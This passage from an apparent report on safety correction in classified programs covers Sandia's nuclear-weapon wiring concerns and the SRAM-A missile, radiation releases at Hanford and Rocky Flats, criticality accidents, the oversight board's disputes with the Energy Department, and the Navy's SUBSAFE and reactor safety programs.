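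Spray also began showing officials burned circuit boards from his tests and from real accidents. One of the first audiences included Graves and Donald Cotter, a former Sandia manager who had become the Defense Secretary's assistant for atomic energy. Stevens heard that both reacted so angrily that their comments "defied reason". He estimates that by mid-1985 Sandia had given about 245 briefings to some 2,200 people, about 800 of them from outside the laboratory. By 1990 the total had reached about 5,000. The outsiders included generals, senior civilians and scientific advisers, so ignorance cannot explain the delay after 1975.

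The government responded mainly with a series of studies. Stevens considered the first, a joint review of the whole stockpile that began in 1975, excellent technical work, but it led to no repairs. In September 1980, a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. Roger Batzel, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, later told a closed Senate hearing that the result could have been worse than Chernobyl if the wind had blown in another direction. Three days after the fire, a fuel leak at Damascus, Arkansas, led to an explosion in a missile silo. The blast killed one airman, injured 21 other people and threw a nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate.

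The Mark 28 bomb had been high on Sandia's list of concerns. Work on refitting it began in 1984, stopped a year later when the money ran out, and resumed in 1988. In 1985 a presidential task group called it "distressing" that officials had known of a technical remedy since 1973 but had not started modifying weapons until 1984.

New and old weapons belonged to the same secret program, and the same engineers understood the flaw in both. New designs got the remedy sooner because Peurifoy could block them and because adding a device costs less before a weapon enters production. He had to persuade the organization that owned the older weapons.

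### Why the military resisted

The armed forces had several reasons to resist refits, some of them good. One was the cost, which the government estimated at $360 million for the Air Force's two most common bombs. In 1979 the Pentagon agreed to schedule refits as long as they did not interfere with buying new weapons.

Commanders also wanted weapons that would always work when ordered, and safety devices had failed before. Batteries in the early locks ran down without warning, so the weapons could not be unlocked. In the mid-1960s, a faulty safety mechanism in a type of submarine missile warhead left the Navy with almost no confidence that the warheads would explode, and it had to replace them all.

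Making a weapon safer could also make it less capable. The less sensitive explosive has about two-thirds the energy of the ordinary kind, pound for pound, so a warhead needs more of it. According to the House Armed Services Committee, using it in the Trident II submarine missile would have meant carrying seven warheads instead of eight, giving up perhaps 10% of the range, or accepting a modestly smaller yield. In 1983 officials chose the ordinary explosive because they judged that the missiles were isolated enough from the public for the safety benefit to be minor.

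By the late 1980s the Air Force also argued that it had improved fire control since Grand Forks and would soon retire the few unmodified weapons that remained. It had changed its firefighting and its engine-starting drills. But the unmodified weapons included the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that Fowler's letter had covered, and in 1988 the Air Force still had about a thousand of them on alert bombers. By 1989 the government expected that replacing them would take until at least 1998.

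The review process also favored the military. The committee's physicists found that the service that used a weapon always chaired the group that reviewed its safety. Most members of the group were officers or civilians who reported to that service. The physicists wanted officials to have to show that a weapon was safe, instead of waiting for evidence that it was dangerous. But the system could act quickly when both departments agreed, and the physicists praised the rapid modification of nuclear artillery shells after a serious safety concern arose.

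### From closed briefings to the newspapers

In 1988 the Department of Energy, which had taken over the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work, commissioned Gordon Moe to review how it managed weapon safety. Moe was a security consultant who had once worked at Sandia and in the White House. He was an outsider with a security clearance, but he was hardly detached, because Peurifoy was his panel's technical adviser and Stevens was a consultant to it. The panel used the SRAM-A as its main example of mismanagement. It concluded that "attention to safety has waned" and that the potential for an accident would remain "unacceptably high" until officials resolved the problems. Moe briefed officials in both departments and recalled that "nothing much happened".

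Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, signed a letter of concern early in 1989 but received no reply. He had softened its wording and addressed it to the acting head of the Energy Department's weapons programs instead of a more senior official, hoping to preserve good relations.

On April 26, 1989, Senator John Glenn visited Sandia while campaigning for a colleague, and Peurifoy briefed him. When Glenn asked what Energy Secretary James Watkins thought of the problem, Peurifoy replied that Watkins did not know about it. Glenn was about to travel with Watkins and promised to raise it. Moe then briefed Watkins, who took it up with Defense Secretary Dick Cheney. That fall the two departments set up a safety committee, which commissioned a study of the SRAM-A, but the missiles stayed on the bombers. When Energy officials tried to mention the warhead's problems in the annual safety report to the President,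 Pentagon officials objected and held up the report for more than three months.

In May 1990 the directors of the three weapons laboratories testified to Congress. The Roanoke Times (1990), reprinting a *Washington Post* story on May 24, reported that they had unanimously recommended taking the SRAM-A off alert bombers. Their testimony was impromptu and seemed to surprise both departments. Senator James Exon, who chaired the subcommittee, said any reasonable person would conclude that the government should change how it deployed the missile. Stevens dates the first *Post* story to May 25, which must be slightly too late because the reprint ran on May 24.

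In early June the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford, to investigate. On June 8 Cheney ordered the missiles off the alert bombers while the departments finished their study, which found in July that the missile's safety was inadequate. Cheney made his order permanent in early December, and the Drell panel published its report later that month. The panel cannot have forced the withdrawal, since Cheney had ordered it six months before the panel reported.

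The timing suggests that publicity led Cheney to take the missile off alert. In the thirteen months after Glenn's visit, private pressure from a senator and a cabinet secretary had produced a committee and an unfinished study. Cheney acted about two weeks after the newspaper reports. The panel wrote that the missile came off alert "following public disclosure of the safety concern". But Cheney might have acted that summer anyway, once he had the study's results. The end of the Cold War had also made it easier to take missiles off alert.

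The publicity also depended on people with clearances. Reporters could not have tested a warhead's wiring, and Congress could hear expert testimony because the laboratories had spent years on the problem. Stevens calls it "nonsensical" to credit the laboratory directors with the result. He credits persistence, knowledge of how the system worked, luck and "a leak to the media". The engineers also suffered professionally. Peurifoy received a poor performance rating in 1989, and Moe left his firm after his campaign apparently displeased its military clients.

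Taking the missiles off alert did not repair them. The Drell panel objected that the Air Force would keep them in reserve and might load them again in a crisis, when an accident would be especially dangerous. In 1990 only 52% of the stockpile had Sandia's full set of devices. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, written in the mid-1990s, reports that retiring weapons had by then done the most to resolve the panel's concerns. It describes the weapons the country planned to keep as fully protected against an accidental nuclear explosion, though not against every release of plutonium. Much of the correction came from scrapping weapons the country no longer wanted. Counting from the Fowler letter, the correction lag was more than fifteen years for the SRAM-A's alert duty and about twenty for the whole stockpile.

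### Whether the safety record was luck

No American nuclear weapon has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. The House Armed Services Committee's panel commended both departments for this and praised the armed services for their care. On this favorable reading, the system worked at Thule, where the explosive in four bombs detonated without causing a nuclear explosion. The Strategic Air Command then ended the flights that had exposed bombs to such crashes, and by 1990 no further accident had scattered plutonium.

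Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* instead treats Thule as a case in which a safeguard created a new danger. The bomber was there to watch the base's early-warning radar so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a broken communications link, but this meant flying nuclear weapons close to the radar. Had the bomber crashed into the radar station instead of the ice, commanders in the United States could have lost contact with both at once, which is what they would have expected to see in an attack. Normal accident theory predicts that safeguards will sometimes backfire like this. Fred Iklé, a former senior Pentagon official, thought that a nuclear explosion at Thule would have brought the country very close to accidental war.

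The favorable reading is right about the bombs' cores, which engineers had designed to survive such an accident without a nuclear explosion. It is less convincing on how well the military learned. According to Stevens, officials had supposedly cut back the airborne patrols before Thule because they were expensive and missiles were taking over their role, so the Air Force gave up little by ending them. Even after the Fowler letter, the Air Force kept the SRAM-A on alert beside runways until 1990.

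The fact that no accident caused a nuclear explosion does not show how safe the wiring was. Suppose that 1,000 weapons went through accidents and incidents, and that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of detonating. That risk would be a thousand times the 1968 limit, yet there would still be about a 37% chance that none detonated.

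## American nuclear weapons plants

A chain of government factories made the bombs that worried Sandia's engineers. Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium. Rocky Flats, near Denver, shaped it into bomb cores, and Pantex, in Texas, assembled the weapons. Private companies ran the plants under contract to the Atomic Energy Commission, which set production targets, wrote the safety rules and judged whether the contractors had followed them. Congress broke up the commission in the mid-1970s and gave the licensing of commercial power reactors to a separate regulator. The weapons plants went to what became the Department of Energy, which continued to regulate itself. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a department presentation, still describes the Secretary of Energy as both "operator and regulator" of these facilities.

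Classification made it hard for anyone else to check. Some of it had little to do with keeping information from the Soviet Union. According to Goodman, who studied the government's deliberate releases of radiation for a presidential committee in the 1990s, the commission's insurance branch came to have a formal role in declassification, which was to protect the commission and its officials from legal liability.

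### Iodine from Hanford

To extract plutonium, Hanford's workers dissolved irradiated uranium fuel in acid, which released radioactive gases. The most dangerous to people living nearby was iodine-131, which settles on pasture, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland. Children are especially vulnerable. Half of the iodine decays every eight days, so the simplest precaution is to store the fuel before dissolving it. After 16 days a quarter of the iodine remains, and after 90 days about one part in 2,400 remains.

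On the night of December 2, 1949, Hanford deliberately processed fuel without the usual cooling period in an experiment known as the Green Run. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb that August. The Air Force wanted to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium production from the air, and it suspected that Soviet plants were using freshly irradiated, or "green", fuel. ACHRE, the presidential advisory committee on human radiation experiments, found that Hanford dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, when 90 to 100 days had become common. Workers also left off the scrubbers, which normally removed an estimated 90% of the iodine from the exhaust. The committee estimated that roughly 8,000 curies of iodine were released (a curie is a unit of radioactivity). A later reanalysis, *Green Run*, used measurements of xenon released in the same experiment to estimate about 11,000 curies, give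 or take 3,000.

According to Gizmodo's *The Secret 1949 Radiation Experiment*, the 1949 release at Hanford was two to three times as large as intended. Carl Gamertsfelder, a Hanford scientist, recalled that he and his colleagues knew the weather conditions and did not want to go ahead that night. The National Park Service's *The Green Run* (2023) traces the iodine on vegetation from Kettle Falls, near the Canadian border, to Klamath Falls in southern Oregon, and nobody warned the people who lived between them.

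The public learned about the planned release of radiation at Hanford in February 1986, when the Department of Energy made public 19,000 pages of the site's early records, which citizens' groups and reporters had been requesting. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, listed a dozen other planned releases in Utah, New Mexico and Tennessee that the public had not known about.

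The Green Run became the best-known of Hanford's releases, but it was a small part of the total. After the documents came out, the government paid for a study to reconstruct the doses residents had received, under an independent panel chaired by the radiation scientist John Till. According to a summary of the study's first results by WISE, an antinuclear information service, Hanford released 450,000 curies of iodine-131 from 1944 to 1947, including 340,000 in 1945 alone. The 1945 releases came from ordinary production and were about 40 times the committee's figure for the Green Run.

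Hanford's staff had already corrected much of this problem in secret. Radiation specialists there understood the danger from iodine and pressed for longer cooling, and by the time of the Green Run, routine releases had fallen far below their 1945 level. But residents didn't learn of the releases until about forty years later, so they could not protect themselves by, for example, keeping children off local milk. It is less clear how much harm the iodine did. In 2002 a federally funded study of about 3,400 people who had lived near Hanford as children found no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease, but researchers had to reconstruct those doses decades later, and the uncertainty could hide a modest effect.

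### Fires and leaking drums at Rocky Flats

Plutonium metal can catch fire by itself in air, so workers at Rocky Flats handled it through gloves fixed into the walls of sealed boxes. On September 11, 1957, plutonium ignited in one of these boxes and set fire to its plastic windows. The fire spread to the combustible exhaust filters that were supposed to keep plutonium dust inside the building. Firefighters tried carbon dioxide first. When that failed, they used water, despite the risk that it would help start a chain reaction. Newspapers reported the fire briefly, but most people nearby learned how serious it had been only after the next large fire.

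The 1969 fire started on May 11 in another building. Its lines of connected boxes still had plastic windows, and engineers had added large amounts of combustible material to shield workers from radiation. As at the Fermi reactor, a safety feature made the accident worse. The fire destroyed much of the production line, though most of the plutonium stayed inside the building. The plant's managers had investigated the 1957 fire and knew that these materials burned, so the correction lag for this hazard was at least eleven years.

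Smoke from the 1969 fire was visible from outside the plant, and a group of Colorado scientists asked its operators to test the surrounding soil. When they declined, Edward Martell, a radiochemist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in nearby Boulder, took samples himself with a colleague. In early 1970 they reported plutonium well beyond the fence, at levels far above the worldwide fallout from weapons tests. The Atomic Energy Commission confirmed the contamination but traced most of it to leaking drums of plutonium-contaminated oil rather than the fire. The plant had stored the drums outdoors for years, and the wind had blown the contaminated soil eastward.

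Martell went looking for fallout from the fire and found plutonium outside the plant, but most of it had come from leaking drums. Plant staff had known about the leaks for years and had removed the drums and paved over the spot, but no one had told the public that plutonium had left the site. Martell could find it without a security clearance because anyone with the right laboratory could test soil from outside the fence.

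Outside regulation came later. The department had argued that federal hazardous waste rules did not apply to its weapons plants, but in 1984 a court ruled, in a case about Oak Ridge, that they did. The ruling gave environmental agencies a legal basis for regulating the plants. On June 6, 1989, more than 70 agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the department's Rocky Flats plant. Three years earlier, department officials had warned in an internal memorandum that some of the plant's waste operations were illegal. Plutonium work there stopped later in 1989 and never resumed.

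In March 1992 Rockwell International, the contractor, pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid a fine of $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals. Members of the grand jury had wanted to indict some, including department officials, and objected to the plea. Rockwell's defenders pointed out that the department had known about the practices and paid the company to keep production going. Both complaints concern the department's dual role as Rockwell's customer and the agency responsible for enforcing the rules.

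### Counting accidental chain reactions

The best long record of accidents at plants in several countries is a review that McLaughlin and colleagues, an American and Russian team, published in 2000. It describes 60 criticality accidents, the kind that had worried Feynman at Oak Ridge, but leaves out accidents in large power reactors. Thirty-eight of the 60 happened in experiments and research reactors, including the two that killed Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin. The other 22 happened in plants that processed uranium or plutonium, and they killed nine people.

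| Decade | Soviet Union or Russia | United States | Britain | Japan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1960s | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 1970s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1980s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1990s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 22 |

Accidents became less frequent after American sites began to share reports, but the timing is only weak evidence that sharing caused the decline. In June 1958, uranium solution at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge ran into a 55-gallon drum and began a chain reaction that irradiated eight workers. Oak Ridge published an account, yet five more American accidents followed over the next six years, including one at a private plant in Rhode Island. After 1964 there was only one more. Los Alamos published the first edition of its review in 1967, too late to have started the decline, although reports on individual accidents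 had circulated before then.

The United States also stopped enriching uranium for weapons in 1964 and began closing plutonium reactors, so its plants had less dangerous material to process. Falling production cannot be the whole explanation, because Soviet accidents became rare after 1968 while Soviet production stayed high. Better equipment probably mattered in both countries. More neutrons escape from a narrow pipe than from a wide tank before hitting another nucleus, so a chain reaction is much less likely in the pipe, however careless the operator is. After an accident killed a worker at Los Alamos in December 1958, the laboratory replaced its large tanks with pipes six inches across. Managers later had a financial motive to prevent accidents too. According to the American Nuclear Society, a criticality accident since the mid-1970s has tended to shut a plant for a very long time, and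 some plants never reopened.

Americans could not read Soviet accident reports, although Soviet specialists could read the published American ones. On January 2, 1958, five months before the Y-12 accident, workers at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium complex in the Urals, tilted a vessel of uranium solution by hand to empty it. The liquid changed shape as it moved, the workers' bodies reflected neutrons back into it, and three of the workers died within days. Of the 20 such accidents at plants up to 1980, a Western engineer could have found only eight, because the other 12 were Soviet.

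After Russian authors contributed their records, the joint review showed that the two countries had independently made the same mistake. All but one of the 22 accidents involved liquids, usually in vessels of an unsafe shape. The review cannot show which country was safer per ton of material processed, because nobody has published comparable throughput figures. A lack of reports from elsewhere was only part of the problem, since seven of the 13 Soviet and Russian accidents happened at Mayak, where managers could have learned from their own.

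### A board of cleared outsiders

By the late 1980s the revelations from Hanford and other plants had persuaded Congress that the department should not be the only judge of its own safety. In September 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent agency with five seats for nuclear safety experts, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Its technical staff hold security clearances, and some work full-time at the plants as resident inspectors. The board oversees how workers assemble and dismantle weapons but has no say over weapon design, so problems like the SRAM-A's wiring fell outside its remit.

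Like Stan Spray's test group at Sandia, the board cannot order changes. Its strongest tool is a formal recommendation to the Secretary of Energy, who may reject it but must answer publicly. For most of its history the board also published its inspectors' weekly reports from classified sites, a kind of information that Denver residents could not get about Rocky Flats in 1957.

In 2012 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board warned that a fire in a disused building at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina could spread leftover plutonium dust to workers nearby. The Department of Energy accepted the board's recommendation and reduced the fire hazard, and the board voted to close the matter in 2025. In 2019 the board made a recommendation about the same site's tritium plant, which handles a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. It feared that a fire started by an earthquake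 could harm workers near the plant. The department rejected this recommendation. The board could then only ask for annual progress reports on the department's own improvements, and it did not receive the one due in April 2026.

The board also gives workers someone outside the plant to complain to. After workers at Pantex alleged problems with the quality checks on parts that keep nuclear explosives safe during assembly, the board investigated. In October 2025 it sent the department 19 suggested improvements and published a version of its findings. Peurifoy had needed a chance visit from a senator to raise the same kind of concern with someone outside.

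### Two attempts to limit the board's access

The law requires the Secretary to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considers necessary for its work. In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which let the department decide what the board needed and withhold drafts and internal deliberations. Congress responded in the defense act for fiscal year 2020 by amending the law to narrow the Secretary's power to refuse access and to make clear that the board could see deliberative documents, as long as it did not publish them. HSToday's *DOE and Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Should Together Strengthen Oversight* summarizes the auditors' finding that some of the order's restrictions had no basis in law. The department replaced the order in June 2020, and in 2022 the two agencies signed an agreement on access.

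That correction took about two years and depended on the board being able to complain and Congress being willing to act. The board needs three members for a quorum, but it has since fallen to two, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025 (Office of the Inspector General, 2025), and then to one. Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, reported that Thomas Summers left in October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member. Her term ends in October 2027, and as of July 2026 President Trump had announced no nominees. According to The Spokesman-Review, auditors warned that after a year without a quorum the board would lose the power to issue formal recommendations, the only advice the Secretary must answer publicly.

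In July 2025 the DNFSB (2025) told Congress that the department had denied it nothing in the previous six months. On March 10, 2026, two senior department officials, one of them Sosson, sent the department's field office managers new instructions not to give the board draft safety standards or deliberative information. Managers who thought a request might exceed the board's authority were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters.

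The officials argued that the board is an advisory body, that Congress excluded the safety of atomic weapons from its functions, and that the department has to protect the confidentiality of executive decisions. They were right that the board only advises. But as the DNFSB (2026) replied in April, the clause that excludes weapon safety also grants the board any weapons information it needs for its other work. The 2018 order had taken the same position on drafts, and Congress changed the law in response. The text of the law supports the board's position on both weapons information and drafts, though no court has ruled on either.

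The dispute soon affected inspections. The board's staff had been reviewing the electrical testers that Pantex technicians connect to nuclear explosives. A faulty tester could send current into a weapon, the hazard Sandia spent decades trying to eliminate through design. The day after the March instructions, the department's weapons branch paused its cooperation while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction. In July the DNFSB (2026) reported eight explicit denials in six months and called its access problems "the most significant in its history". The denials covered a regular call on which the weapons sites share safety problems and lessons. The staff still received the slides but could not hear the discussion.

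Outsiders also lost access. The board stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports that summer while it worked with the department on how to review documents for sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. In *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, Neugeboren (2026) found that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site in late November.

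### Safety orders rewritten in private

The Department of Energy governs its facilities partly through federal regulations, which it must give public notice to change, and partly through internal orders, which it can change without notice. In May 2025 Trump ordered it to have three experimental commercial reactors running by July 4, 2026, under its own authority instead of the civilian regulator's. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) revealed in January that officials had rewritten more than a dozen orders for these reactors and shared them with the companies involved but not with the public, although the orders were not classified.

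The new versions were more than 750 pages shorter, a cut of about two-thirds. They dropped the principle that operators should keep radiation doses as far below the legal limit as they reasonably can. They also dropped the requirement that each critical safety system have one engineer responsible for understanding it, and they raised the worker dose that triggers an official accident investigation. The department said it had removed unnecessary burdens without jeopardizing safety. Kathryn Huff, who ran its nuclear energy office until 2024, agreed that the principle on doses was worth reconsidering, because managers had often applied it too stringently. But she thought the public should have been able to discuss the looser environmental rules.

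NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reported that the department posted the orders about a month after the first story. As with the SRAM-A, publicity worked faster than private channels, but this time it only let the public read the rules, which stayed in force.

A wider rewrite, called Project Velocity, followed for the national laboratories and weapons plants. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) announced the new directives on August 13 and cited three decades of outside reviews that had found the old ones needlessly complex. Laboratory directors reasonably complained that officials had often written rules in response to particular incidents and then found them politically hard to remove, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform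 As Key*. Some of those rules may no longer be needed, but others may still be preventing similar accidents.

The department published these directives, but it had stopped using its established process for letting its own safety experts and the board comment on drafts. In a letter posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur said the department had revised 46 directives and cancelled four. They asked the department's inspector general on November 20 to investigate who had chosen the changes and on what evidence. They were concerned, among other things, that the changes eliminate standardized reporting of incidents and injuries. If they are right, staff at one plant will find it harder to learn from an accident at another site, even if the report is unclassified.

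## The US Navy's nuclear submarines

The US Navy classifies much about its nuclear submarines, including how deep they can dive and how their reactors work. Like the Department of Energy at the weapons plants, it has mostly judged its own safety. But after the submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy set up a new safety program within months and has never lost a submarine certified under it. No other secret program in this comparison offers stronger evidence that a classified organization can correct itself.

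### The loss of *Thresher*

*Thresher* was the first of a new class of fast, quiet submarines. Its test depth, the deepest it was supposed to go, was reportedly 1,300 feet, compared with 700 feet for earlier designs. On April 10, 1963, after nine months in the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, it sank during a deep test dive about 220 miles east of Cape Cod.

A court of inquiry could not establish the cause but thought the engine room had probably flooded. Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's account of the likely sequence in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A pipe joint failed, and the crew could not reach the equipment needed to stop the flooding. Salt spray short-circuited electrical gear, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew then tried to surface by forcing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice blocked the air lines.

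Investigators learned about the ice by testing a sister ship, *Tinosa*, at a pier. Air cools as its pressure drops, and moisture in the air froze on the strainers that kept dirt out of the valves. Crews had previously tested such systems for only a few seconds at shallow depth, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article by researchers who had sued the Navy to get the inquiry's records released.

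The Navy had been warned that silver-brazed pipe joints like *Thresher*'s had failed on other submarines after passing pressure tests. In early 1962, engineers developed an ultrasonic test that could find bad joints. *Thresher* had about 3,000 joints exposed to sea pressure. The shipyard tested 145 of the original ones, then stopped to avoid delaying the ship further. About 14% were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints if the rest were similar. Senior officers, including the admiral who ran the shipyard, reasoned that any original joint that had survived more than 40 trips to test depth must be sound, an example of what Vaughan later named the normalization of deviance.

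A second warning came from Hyman Rickover, the admiral in charge of the Navy's reactors. He testified that the plan for *Thresher*'s first deep dive in 1961 had been unsafe, and that he had made the Navy slow it down. But the captain and executive officer who planned the fatal dive had been aboard for only three months and had no experience with deep-diving submarines. They scheduled a two-hour descent before a more careful six-hour one, and nobody senior reviewed the plan.

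Bruce Rule, an acoustics expert who testified in 1963, believes that the engine room never flooded, because underwater microphones picked up no sound of high-pressure water striking the inside of the hull, according to The Day's *Retired submariner hopes to shine new light on sinking of the Thresher*. In *55 Years After Thresher Disaster, Navy Still Keeps Secrets on Sub Loss* (2018), Rule recalls that Navy commanders tried to make him change his testimony. The Navy told the Daily Herald that it stands by the court's conclusions. If Rule is right, the joints did not sink *Thresher*, though they still needed fixing. The propulsion and ballast failures would matter either way.

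### How SUBSAFE works

In June 1963, less than two months after the sinking, the Navy created the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE. In December it issued the criteria each submarine had to meet. It had already restricted how deep its submarines could dive, and each one stayed restricted until it met the criteria. This gave the officers who used the submarines a reason to want the repairs. The Air Force had no such reason to fix the SRAM-A missile, which it kept on alert, unmodified, for fifteen years after Sandia's written warning.

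SUBSAFE is deliberately limited to keeping water out of a submarine and getting the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Other Navy programs deal with fires, weapons and reactors. For each submarine, engineers draw a boundary around the structures and systems that matter for SUBSAFE's two tasks, and special rules apply to all work inside that boundary.

Before a shipyard replaces a length of seawater pipe, someone must authorize opening the boundary. The yard must show that the new pipe is made of the correct material, the welder signs for the weld, inspectors record their tests, and a separate reviewer checks the file. If the records are missing, the Navy will not certify the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", in Sullivan's words. The Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine.

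Three separate offices have to agree before a submarine goes to sea. The program manager is responsible for cost and schedule. A technical authority sets the engineering standards and decides whether to allow exceptions. A safety and quality office audits the work. The program manager presents the case for certification with the other two present, and any of the three can stop the process until the Navy resolves a problem.

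The engineering office is an independent technical authority, meaning a body inside the organization that sets safety requirements, can refuse waivers and is not responsible for meeting the schedule. It has more power than Stan Spray's test group at Sandia, which could only persuade. It also covers submarines already in service, whereas Robert Peurifoy could block only new weapons. Its independence is limited because all three offices belong to the Navy.

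Auditors examine each submarine after construction and every major overhaul. They also visit shipyards, contractors and the Navy's own headquarters to check whether people are following the rules. Every year the staff of the command that runs SUBSAFE watch a video about *Thresher* and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

Standards slipped despite these routines. In 1984 the command ordered a review of the whole program, and the following year it made the safety office independent. The new office's audits found discrepancies, and several components failed. A panel of senior engineers concluded that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals. The loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made the review more urgent, but the Navy had started it on its own initiative, without having lost another submarine.

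### Losses before and after 1963

By Sullivan's count, the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the next forty years it lost one, *Scorpion*.

This comparison is too generous to SUBSAFE, because many of the submarines lost earlier were much cruder. Between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines, or one every six years: *Cochino* to a battery explosion and fire in 1949, *Stickleback* to a collision in 1958, and *Thresher*. At that rate, the Navy could have expected to lose six or seven more by 2003, with about a 1 in 100 chance of losing no more than one. So submarines probably did become safer, but SUBSAFE cannot have been the only reason, because it does not cover fires or collisions.

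*Scorpion* sank southwest of the Azores in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy had planned to do the post-*Thresher* safety work during maintenance at Norfolk, according to EBSCO's *Scorpion Disappearance (ship)*. 19FortyFive reports that *Scorpion* instead got a shortened overhaul in 1967 because the fleet needed the submarine, and that it went back to sea uncertified.

Sullivan told Congress that SUBSAFE would not have saved *Scorpion*. That may be true, but the Navy has never established why *Scorpion* sank. The correction lag was also longer than SUBSAFE's quick start suggests. The Navy had its new criteria about eight months after *Thresher* sank, but *Scorpion* was still at sea without meeting them more than five years after that loss.

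### Rickover's reactor organization

Rickover ran the Navy's reactor program, now known as Naval Reactors, for 34 years. The director now serves an eight-year term, the longest fixed term in the US military, and so is still in charge when the consequences of most decisions appear. The program controls everything from reactor design to disposal and trains the operators.

The Navy's nuclear propulsion program was designed to bring bad news to its director quickly. NASA (2003) found that about 40 people reported directly to him. Captains of nuclear ships wrote to him every three months while their ships were operating and every month while they were in maintenance. When a headquarters engineer drafted a technical letter, the director received a copy on pink paper and could stop the letter from going out. Engineers who disagreed with a decision and could not resolve the disagreement wrote a formal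 dissent, and the director heard both sides. If nobody objected, managers were supposed to look for objections themselves.

Crews also had to report small problems such as blown fuses and loose wires. Soon after an incident, the people involved met to establish what had happened, with instructions not to assign blame. Headquarters reviewed the report and sent it to other parts of the program. Peurifoy, by contrast, designed nuclear weapons for years without access to many of their accident reports. In the terms of high reliability theory, Naval Reactors is close to being closed to outsiders but open internally.

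SUBSAFE separates safety from management, but Naval Reactors does not. Naval Reactors has a reactor safety section, but that section has no special veto, and all engineers are responsible for the safety of their own work. The director answers for both safety and the program's schedule. The arrangement depends heavily on a director who wants to hear objections.

Some outsiders with security clearances also reviewed the program's work. Rickover held a position in the Atomic Energy Commission as well as the Navy, so the commission's own staff were hardly independent of him, but its advisory committee on reactor safety reviewed his designs. That committee and the civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission later read the program's classified safety analyses of new reactors. Rickover also had support outside the Navy, in Congress. When the Navy passed him over for promotion in the early 1950s, which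 would have ended his career, members of Congress pressed it to reconsider.

GAO (1991) gives a less flattering account of this oversight. Its auditors found that the program had historically been exempt from most outside oversight and that it dealt with the regulator voluntarily. To investigate allegations of unsafe conditions at one of the program's laboratories, they invited more than 4,000 workers there to contact them privately, took their own air samples and read over 1,700 incident reports. It had taken more than forty years for outsiders to check the program's laboratories this thoroughly. The auditors found no significant reactor accident and no sign that managers were classifying documents to hide problems, but they thought that secrecy had fed public mistrust.

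By 2003 the Navy had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If the risk was constant, the true rate was about 95% likely to be below one accident in 1,800 reactor-years. But a reactor can shut down safely and still endanger the ship, and the Navy counted no reactor accident on the day *Thresher* sank. In 1961 Rickover had agreed to run *Thresher*'s coolant pumps at high speed during deep dives. At that speed the pumps needed power from the steam-driven generators, so if the generators stopped, the pumps stopped too and the reactor shut itself down. At low speed they could have run on the battery. Rickover's organization had also worked out how to drive a submarine to the surface on the heat left in a reactor after a shutdown, but approved the procedure for general use only after the sinking.

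### A model for NASA

In August 2002, NASA began studying how the Navy kept its submarines safe. Six months later, the Space Shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended that NASA learn from the Navy's SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors programs.

The board admired the Navy mainly for keeping control of technical requirements away from managers who had to worry about cost and schedule. At NASA the shuttle program controlled both engineering and safety, so the people who wanted to launch could also waive the rules. The board also admired the Navy's reluctance to grant waivers, its insistence on hearing minority opinions and its habit of teaching from past accidents.

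The Navy's good safety record depended partly on the openness of other organizations. Since 1996 Naval Reactors had trained more than 5,000 people using NASA's Challenger accident, which was possible because the accident's investigators had published their findings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had not used any of its own accidents to train new engineers or future managers. The Navy also received the civilian regulator's bulletins about faulty pumps and circuit breakers, and checked whether its own reactors used the same parts. Civilian engineers could learn much less from the Navy because most of the reactor program's technical requirements were classified.

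The board's endorsement is limited evidence because the board chose organizations that already had good records and did not look for others with similar rules and worse results. The Berkeley researchers had chosen aircraft carriers in the same way. A submarine in trouble can often surface or return to port, while a shuttle could not turn back once it had begun to re-enter the atmosphere.

### Closed files and forged tests

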